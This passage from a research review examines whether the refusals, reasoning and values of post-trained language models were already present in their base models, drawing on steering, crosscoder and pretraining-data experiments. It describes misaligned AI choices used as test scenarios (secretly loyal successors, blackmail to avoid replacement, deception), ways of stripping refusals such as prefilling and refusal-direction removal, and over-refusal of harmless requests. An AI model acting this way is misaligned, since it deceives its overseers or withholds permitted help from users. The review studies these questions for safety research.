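They also provide little evidence about where the line falls between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. The base and chat models both refused about 3% of harmless requests, but ordinary harmless requests are far from any sensible line, so two models could treat all of them the same way and still differ on most borderline cases.

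Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show how far training can move the line. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The harmful requests in those examples stayed the same, but the form of the responses changed. Some began with a standard refusal followed by an explanation, and others contained only one of the two. The team then tested the models on harmful requests and on safe requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama 3.1 8B answered these shares of the requests in one test set of each kind:

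| Form of the safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Safe but dangerous-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 80% |

In Kim and Kim's tests, the four models performed almost the same on the first set of harmful requests but differed on harmless ones. One refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on explanations gave instructions. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. On a second set of harmful requests, models trained only on explanations answered 6%, while Llama answered 2% and Mistral answered none after training on the standard format. A developer may therefore have to accept a few more harmful answers to get many fewer mistaken refusals.

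### How refusal differs from reasoning

The studies of RLVR and the studies of refusal both compare a base model with its post-trained version, and both sometimes conclude that the behaviour was "already there". But they are asking about different things:

| | Reasoning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Can the base model produce the behaviour at all? | Researchers disagree about the hardest problems | Yes, almost always |
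| What is in dispute? | Whether training adds solutions the base model could not reach | How often the model refuses, and which requests |
| What decides whether a response is right? | A checker outside the model | The developer's policy |
| What should researchers measure? | Success over many attempts, with checks for luck | Rates on harmful, harmless and borderline requests |

A single refusal from a post-trained model is almost no evidence that post-training added a capability, because nobody doubts that the base model could have written it. In reasoning, one sound solution that the base model never reaches can be important evidence of this.

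Another difference is that developers set the standard for refusal but not for mathematics. A developer chooses which mathematics problems to train on but can't decide that 17 × 23 is 400. It can decide whether its assistant should explain how a historical poison worked. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an approach called safe completions, which aims to be as helpful as possible within the company's safety policy instead of refusing outright. A reply that declines the whole request and offers nothing else might have counted as correct under the older approach and as needlessly unhelpful under the newer one, even for the same request.

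Some boundaries are still better than others. Laws limit what a developer may allow, and people can object that a policy is too strict or too lax. More samples from the base model won't settle that argument, because they can show only whether some character in the base model already had the same boundary. A boundary can be new even if every sentence the model uses to enforce it is familiar, as with an assistant that refuses questions about only one brand of printer.

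### Does refusing well take an ability?

Someone might object that this comparison makes refusal look too easy. Writing a refusal takes no skill, but to refuse the right requests the model must recognize harm, which it may be unable to do. A model that knows no chemistry can't tell which question about cleaning products would lead to a toxic gas, and a stronger tendency to refuse would make it turn down more of the harmless questions too.

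The objection is correct, and it means good refusal, like honesty about uncertainty, needs both an ability and a disposition. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives evidence that models keep the two apart internally, with one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. The paper also reports cases where a model internally judged a request harmless but still refused it.

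OLMo 3 acquired knowledge relevant to refusal early in pretraining, but its refusal direction formed mostly in post-training. Reblitz-Richardson measured how the model represents moral content in stories and ethical questions. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, this representation already had a similarity of 0.87 to its form at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training left it almost unchanged.

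The finished model also seemed to use only part of this knowledge when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's internal state between paired requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying only the moral part reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal appeared to depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the study's measure of the gap included zero. In a similar test, Llama 3.1 8B used moral content broadly when refusing, so the finding may not apply to other models.

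The balloon example shows that a missing ability can be hard to tell from a badly trained disposition. A model that refuses to explain how to inflate a balloon may seem unable to recognize a harmless request. But Kim and Kim got fewer such refusals from the same base model by changing the form of 256 training examples, which are unlikely to have taught it much about balloons. Putting explanation-only examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, also helped. At least some of the ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones must therefore have been present already, and training on the standard refusals had taught the models to rely on alarming words.

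The base models' selective refusals in the test by Kissane and colleagues suggest that they could already recognize many kinds of harm in blunt requests. This ability is more likely to be missing when danger depends on specialist knowledge or on how several innocent-looking questions fit together. Researchers can test for it by asking a model whether a request is dangerous and making the request in a separate conversation. If the model identifies the danger and still helps, it lacks the disposition to refuse. If it can't identify the danger, it may lack the ability, and comparing it with its base model becomes much more like an experiment on reasoning. That comparison would have to use accuracy rather than pass@k, because lucky guesses are common on yes-or-no questions.

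## Comparing the internal workings of base and post-trained models

A base model that never checks its work may still contain most of what it needs to do so, but this can't be seen from its behaviour alone. Researchers therefore compare the activations of base and post-trained models. They find a direction or feature in one model, look for it in the other, and add or remove it in that second model to see whether the behaviour changes. The work on the refusal direction followed this pattern.

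Subtracting the average activations on any two sets of texts gives a direction, even if the texts differ only by chance. The evidence that a direction affects the model's behavior comes from steering with it and checking that random directions of the same size don't have the same effect.

Even a careful comparison can support claims of very different strength, and papers often run them together:

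| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model represents a trait | Its activations differ between texts that show the trait and texts that don't |
| The model can act on the trait | It shows the trait when a researcher prompts or steers it to |
| The model acts on the trait by default | It shows the trait often under ordinary prompts, without steering |

None of these claims implies the next. For example, most people can recognize good violin playing but can't play the violin. As with refusal, steering tests only whether a model can act on a trait, which is a capability, and not whether it does so by default, which is a disposition.

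### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the performance of reasoning models by steering their base models. They used nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and another four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was fine-tuned on written reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning.

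The team had each reasoning model write out solutions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a learned list. They kept the list short so that it sorted the sentences into only 5 to 15 categories per model. The categories were meant to capture operations such as checking a result, setting a subgoal or backtracking (dropping one line of reasoning to try another). When the team retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starts, about 93% of its categories matched.

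Next, they looked for a way to trigger each category in the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and marked the points where the two models would have produced different next tokens. At those points, they trained one vector per category to make the reasoning model's token more likely when added to the base model's activations. They left the base model's weights unchanged.

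Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid and gave it new problems. Both models predict the next token from the text so far. If the predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category, adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and outputs the token the base model then generates. A small network, trained along with the vectors, sets the steering strength.

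The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the reasoning models started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Their results on MATH500 were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
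| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones, although the distilled models' published scores on all three mathematics tests average closer to 8%. The 76% is partly due to small models that had little to recover. On MATH500, the smallest model trained with reinforcement learning scored only about 9 points above its base model. Recovery on the two harder tests was between 49% and 60% for the two largest of these models.

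Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations its base model can already perform, while distillation changes the operations themselves. The paper's title covers reasoning models in general, but the results support its claim only for models trained with reinforcement learning.

Control experiments on two of those models show that recovery depends on both the category chosen and the trained vectors themselves. When the team steered with a randomly chosen category, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When they replaced the trained vectors with random directions, the hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model. So these base models can carry out much of the reasoning when steered toward the next step, although they don't do it by default.

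### How much does the hybrid borrow?

One objection is that the trained model still contributes to the result. It processes every word of the solution, its disagreement with the base model determines where to steer, and its activations determine which vector to use. The team also trained the vectors to target its preferred tokens. A beginner at chess would win more games if a master whispered "attack" or "check your king" at the right moments, but we wouldn't credit the beginner with all of the improvement.

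Venhoff and colleagues reply in part that the hybrids for models trained with reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, with a handful of vectors, and that this is too little information to produce correct answers token by token. But choosing one of 15 categories 100 times could convey up to about 390 bits, and specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only about 10. There is no sign that the vectors pass on answers in this way, but the small number of interventions doesn't rule out substantial help.

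Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the accuracy gain from RLVR a base model could recover by using a few of the trained model's tokens, without steering vectors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model attempted 120 AIME problems. Wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its RLVR-trained version, which happened at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's token. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain.

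The trained model's choices mattered here. When the team kept the trained model's usual opening word but inserted the base model's most likely token at each disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The hybrid built by Venhoff and colleagues gets less help from the trained model, which supplies a category and a strength but not a word. Even so, some of the hybrid's recovery could reflect the trained model's ability to identify what a solution needs.

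Part of the gain doesn't depend on such help. Zhang and colleagues also forced the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and then let it continue on its own. This raised accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. One word can't have taught the model any mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to reason better than it did by default.

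A simpler kind of steering worked less well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identifies a small set of features whose removal substantially reduced arithmetic accuracy, but adding them directly to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. The features may help only at the right moments, as Venhoff and colleagues would expect, or training may have added something these features don't capture. A hybrid that used only the base model's activations to decide when to steer would be a better test.

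### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret than the high recovery for the others. Distillation may have taught operations that the base model lacked, or, as the team acknowledges, they may have failed to find the right vectors. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest distilled models and higher for the larger ones, possibly because larger base models can already do more of what the teacher demonstrates.

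Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning change models differently. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares features in a Qwen3 base model as it goes through each kind of training. Fine-tuning quickly added many features specific to the new model and discarded many old ones, while reinforcement learning changed features more gradually.

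*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in behaviour by tracing the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. It examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one of the 18 models began to use "wait" regularly. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning began to use it.

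Of the models in the table above, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, while R1-Distill-32B wrote it about 3 times per thousand tokens. A model can reconsider a step without using this word, so its rarity doesn't show that reinforcement learning failed to teach the habit.

The tracing also shows that a base model's training history matters. In OLMo 3, the word was nearly absent after ordinary pretraining and became common during midtraining, when the developer added examples of reasoning written by other models. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the word's frequency. A researcher who compared only the base and final models would correctly find that the base model already had the habit, but might not realize that it came from those examples.

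Some researchers do report new features after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of RLVR and a clear one by the end, and concludes that training built these reasoning behaviours from scratch. But a feature that is inactive while a model does mathematics might be active when the model reads a legal argument. To show that the features were new, the researchers would have to look for them in the base model on many kinds of text.

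*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for small models trained on a logic task. In these models, reinforcement learning changed which features dominated in the middle of the network, but neither added nor removed information about the concepts tested. The study tested only seven possible concepts, so it could have missed a new one.

### A signal the base model does not act on

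Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid had recovered essentially none of the gap between these two models.

Ward and colleagues had the distilled model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same solutions and recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. To get a direction, they subtracted the base model's average activation over the solutions from these activations.

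Adding this direction to the distilled model increased backtracking about as much as adding a direction taken from the distilled model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently represents something that tends to come before backtracking, perhaps doubt about the argument so far, but doesn't backtrack in response. Fine-tuning seems to have linked this existing representation to backtracking.

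The result therefore supports the claim that the base model represents something relevant to backtracking, but not that the model can use this representation to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that base models may have hidden reasoning abilities that fine-tuning extracts. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the signal didn't cause backtracking until training connected it to that behavior. It also doesn't rule out the ability, since a good prompt might make the base model backtrack without relying on this signal.

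The measurement also calls for caution, because Ward and colleagues counted the words "wait" and "hmm" as signs of backtracking, and the base model may not have learned to use those words that way. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often, though the chosen direction had a much larger effect. The direction was active in much of the text, including places with no backtracking, so it is probably only one part of the mechanism. The study covered only one pair of models.

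### Character traits during pretraining

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same method to character. They introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a finished chat model that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Despite the name, each vector represents one trait rather than a whole character.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when such vectors first appear in a model's training in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They examined 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex and asked what he would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. One version of the description said Alex meant to cause harm, and the other said he was harmless. A judge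 model kept only the coherent answers that showed the intended trait. The vector v is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of answer.

To steer a model, they added the vector to its activations h at one layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical size of the model's activations at that layer, and c is the strength of the push as a fraction of μ. This made the pushes comparable between checkpoints, whose activations differ greatly in size.

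The team could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The traits may have been there even earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent answers. The evil vector reached its full effect very early, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pretraining. The directions kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished assistant. A second model family, Apertus, gave broadly similar results, although early evil vectors had almost no effect on its finished assistant.

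Moskvoretskii and colleagues then compared the stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, only the impolite vector was less effective. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect at the next stage, preference optimization, and RLVR had little further effect. They conclude that post-training suppresses these traits mainly during preference optimization.

This finding is about how easily steering can change the model's behaviour, because the measure is the trait score with steering minus the score without it. If steering raises a model's evil score from 2 to 40 before preference optimization but only from 2 to 15 afterwards, the model has become harder to steer towards evil, but its default behaviour hasn't changed.

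Without steering, the base model's average evil score on neutral prompts was about 1.6 out of 100. Steering raised it by 4 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers extracted the vector and whether the test used a description, a dialogue or a story. The base model therefore represented malice and could express it, but rarely did so without steering.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only changes how strongly it is expressed. The evidence for four separate traits is good, but an assistant's character also depends on how its traits combine and which one takes priority when they conflict. The four traits did not include honesty or concern for the user, so the study provides little direct evidence about where an aligned assistant's values come from.

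### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and pirate, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then mapped the characters by averaging the activations for each role. The characters varied most along a line from fantastical or theatrical figures to analysts, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was very close to the professional end.

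The team defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation across the characters that the model had fully played. When they steered the models away from the Assistant, the models more often took on other identities. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the Chinese company that built it, but when steered it said it was born in São Paulo.

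To test whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from chat versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers in the completions were also more often described as friendly or kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits the traits of helpful human characters and that post-training adds others, such as being an AI.

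They also ran the Gemma base model on the answers that its chat version had written in each role. The main lines of variation were nearly identical in the two models. So the base model represents the differences between these characters, and the steering test shows that it can write as the helpful ones. Neither result means that the Assistant was the base model's default, since the helpful professionals became more common only with steering.

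Post-training does make the Assistant the default, but not a firm one. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues could limit the drift by setting a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis v:

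h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current component, which the formula raises to τ only if it is below τ. With well-chosen settings, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on tests of ability. The models could therefore behave much better on these prompts than they did by default.

The axis measures how much a model is behaving like its usual Assistant, not how good its values are, so it can show only indirectly whether that Assistant has good aims. A character can be calm, professional and dishonest. When Qwen 3 32B played an angel or a demon, its activations were about equally far from the Assistant, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

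### Features found only after post-training

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that post-training adds something new inside a model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. It learns a single list of features, each with one direction per model. If a feature's direction is close to zero in the base model but large in the chat model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

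The standard version of this method counted far too many features as chat-only, meaning present in the chat model but not in the base model. It penalizes large directions, so it can shrink a direction to zero in the base model even though the concept is weakly present there. It can also record one shared concept as two features. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, it reported 3,176 chat-only features, but about two thirds of them failed a check for whether the base model lacked them. An improved version found 134 chat-only features among 73,728, or about 0.2%.

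Several of these features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and another becomes active after the model has refused. Others respond to false statements by the user or to personal questions. For example, "When were you scared?" activates one feature much more strongly than "When are people scared?"

These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese and amplified the feature for harmful requests, it at first declined to give instructions for doing so at home, citing safety precautions, and then offered some general information.

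A small number of features can account for much of the difference in how base and chat models begin their answers. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model. They added the top half to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed about 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few words of an answer, compared with 6% for the bottom half. The test used ordinary requests, so it is evidence about the chat model's default behaviour, at least at the start of its answers.

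Minder and colleagues used the same method to compare ProRL's reasoning model with the model its reinforcement learning started from, and they found no new features. This agrees with the view that reinforcement learning mostly reuses what the model has before that training, although the starting model was already a distilled reasoning model rather than a pretrained base model.

The 134 features may not be new concepts. Minder and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a feature learned in post-training from an old one that now responds in different situations. About 40% of the features are active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The base model may already have had a concept of dangerous requests but not applied it at those markers. Post-training would then have changed when the model uses the concept, much as Venhoff and colleagues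 argue for reasoning.

Post-training may also create features that researchers can't see. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later. Much of the evidence for reuse involves concepts that people readily recognize, such as sarcasm, secrecy or the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. A feature learned in post-training might match no human concept, and researchers might then discard it as noise. The evidence could therefore make reuse look more common than it is.

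Minder and colleagues provide some reassurance on this point. Among the features they ranked, those most specific to the chat model were about as easy to interpret as the rest. But they could score only the features the crosscoder found. Over full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to explain accounted for at least as much of the difference from the base model as all its listed features combined.

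## Training-stage experiments on where an assistant's values come from

Comparing the activations of two models can show that a base model already represented kindness or malice, but not which stage of training made the finished assistant kind. To find out, researchers train several copies of a model, change one stage and keep the others the same. What their results mean depends on what people have in mind when they write that an assistant's values "were already there". They could mean any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

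1. The base model has the concept of an honest, helpful assistant.
2. It can simulate such an assistant when a prompt describes or demonstrates one.
3. It simulates such an assistant by default, whenever the text calls for an AI assistant and leaves its character open.
4. That default assistant already has the particular priorities the developer wants.

An assistant can be honest and helpful and still have the wrong priorities. Two such assistants could disagree about whether to tell a worried parent what a teenager said in confidence, and a developer may want the assistant to put privacy first. Work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis supports the claim about concepts, at least for traits such as friendliness, but the claims about prompting, defaults and priorities need other evidence.

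### Fourteen example conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the early assistant prompt with fourteen example conversations. Two of the researchers invented the conversations, about 4,600 words in all, without tuning them for any test. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations shows it refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet base models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

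The team wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. For each response a to a question q, they calculated log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much more likely the question made the response. The prompt led models to favour the better responses more often, and the largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, did best. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones when unprompted. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on toxic openings the reduction was greatest in the larger models. A large base model could therefore simulate a much better-behaved character than its unprompted text suggested.

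The models scored best on the honesty questions but still made things up in conversation. Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompted model would only imitate an honest expert. For example, it might imply that it could book a flight, which may well be true of an honest person in the training text but can be false of a language model.

The study could say little about defaults. When people compared the models in conversation, the researchers left out models with no prompt at all, because these were unlikely to keep to the dialogue format. But the team did show how training can turn a prompted character into a default one. In a method they called context distillation, they trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original model had behaved with it, by minimizing

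L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The trained model avoided toxic text about as well as the prompted one, and people preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time. The training used no demonstrations beyond the fourteen conversations, so it mainly made permanent a character the base model could already simulate. But the researchers chose that character, and fourteen rude conversations would presumably have produced a rude assistant.

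### Stories about well-behaved AI

A base model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" predicts what an AI would do, and its training text includes stories about HAL 9000 and research papers about deceptive machines. Descriptions of AIs in training text can affect a model's behaviour even without example dialogues. *The persona selection model* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German.

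In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens with good and bad conduct. They compared four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

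The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Some questions came from articles that had also inspired the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that had not. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

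| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would have picked the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, which suggests a weak default more than a bad one. It also counts against the claim that an ordinary base model's default assistant is already reliably good. The 9% reflects a real preference, and about 1% of the training text was enough to produce it.

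All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations followed by preference optimization. When tested afterward with an added system prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good stories 9%. The gap between them shrank by a little under a third, from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 after, though the comparison is only rough because of the added system prompt.

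The model trained on stories of bad behaviour was worse than the ordinary model before post-training, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. This is possibly because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. A base model's default behaviour is therefore not a reliable guide to that of the assistant developers make from it.

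The good stories also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of base-model training. The post-trained model then chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories were present throughout. The stories lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points. The post-training safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by AI, so post-training aimed at those risks might have removed more of the gap.

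### The same stories at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests these stories on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the team trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, around 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and question answering. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the stories.

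On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared on seven tests of conduct in chat, with the model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories scoring about the same on five. The good-story model did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the bad-story model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither.

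Average scores did not differ significantly on the agentic tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Scores on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming did not differ significantly either, so differences in ability are unlikely to have hidden an effect on behavior.

The two studies' findings agree more than their headline conclusions do. Both found an effect in fictional scenarios with two choices, and Tice and colleagues did not test long tasks with real tools, which their small models could not have handled. Under persona selection, stories that gave the Assistant a better character should also have improved its conduct in chats and coding tasks. The models may have learned something narrower, such as how an AI in a story about AI safety tends to choose.

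But 340 million tokens may have been too few to change the character of such a model, or the reinforcement learning may have overridden the change. On nearly all the chat tests, conduct improved as reinforcement learning went on, even though it included no safety training. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may have made AI misconduct more salient to the model, which would explain why even the bad ones seemed to help. It also notes that the effects of an earlier intervention might last better.

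### Writing refusals and moral lessons into the data

Developers can also put a disposition into a base model on purpose. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rewrote harmful web pages as careful explanations and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which a speaker politely refuses. They also wrote moral lessons about the same material and inserted a warning marker into unsafe text. Before any post-training, SafeLM produced harmful continuations of harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary base model.

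Both kinds of model refused almost every harmful request after ordinary safety training. The difference reappeared when the team trained them further on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken refusals. The share of attacks that then succeeded depended on the pretraining data:

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
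| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning markers | about 8% |

Removing harmful text alone did not help, and may have made matters worse. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every training text that named a drug as a way to cause harm but kept texts about side effects. The model learned to refuse direct requests for harm, but attackers still succeeded 31% of the time by writing the first words of its answer, and 43% of the time after further harmless training. The model had inferred how to cause harm by reversing what it had learned about side effects. Adding short safety judgements throughout the training text reduced these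 rates to 8% and 2%.

SafeLM's developers trained its base model to avoid harmful continuations. Finding that disposition in the base model would show that it came before post-training, but not that the model had picked it up from ordinary human writing.

### Values from the first token

Refusing harmful requests is a fairly narrow disposition. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model a whole set of priorities before post-training. They wrote a constitution, a document stating the values they wanted, and had another model use it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection followed a marker that also opens the assistant's turn in later conversations. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only about half a percent to the training text.

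The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They included the reflections throughout pretraining for one version, only in the final stage for another, and not at all for the others. The early and late versions were trained on the same text, and all versions had the same post-training, which used answers written to fit the constitution. The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas they had not been trained for. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug.

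The researchers used the models' choices to rank sixteen values. Truthfulness and justice came first for models trained on the reflections from the start, in line with the constitution. Learning and creativity came first for all the others, including the model trained on the reflections late. The early-trained model also chose risky actions, such as deception, about 19 percentage points less often than the late-trained model. In smaller models with less training, the difference was only about 4 points.

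Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Refusal was also easier to remove than the priorities. When the team deleted the refusal direction from the models' activations, refusals collapsed in every version, but the models with early reflections kept their lead on the dilemmas.

Post-training still mattered a great deal. Most of the advantage on risky choices that came from early reflections was missing when post-training used the datasets' original answers instead of answers from the same persona as the reflections. In another test, the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited such articles at 21% of the usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. So the assistant had taken some of its values from a persona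 it learned in pretraining, which supports persona selection.

Minder and colleagues found that one round of fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations didn't produce these priorities in small models. They go further and conclude that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining, but their experiment supports only the narrower finding. They did not try reinforcement learning. They also measured priorities from the probabilities the models gave to two options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

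Late training was nearly enough in Tice and colleagues' experiments but not here, possibly because their questions closely resembled the stories, while these dilemmas did not resemble the reflections. Late training may teach a model how to act in familiar situations, but values may take longer to generalize to unfamiliar ones. The fading effects at OpenAI would fit this explanation, but nobody has yet compared early and late reflections in a model of that size.

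### Which stage of post-training sets the stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined which part of post-training most influences the values of an ordinary base model. It tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered 550 questions five times each, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

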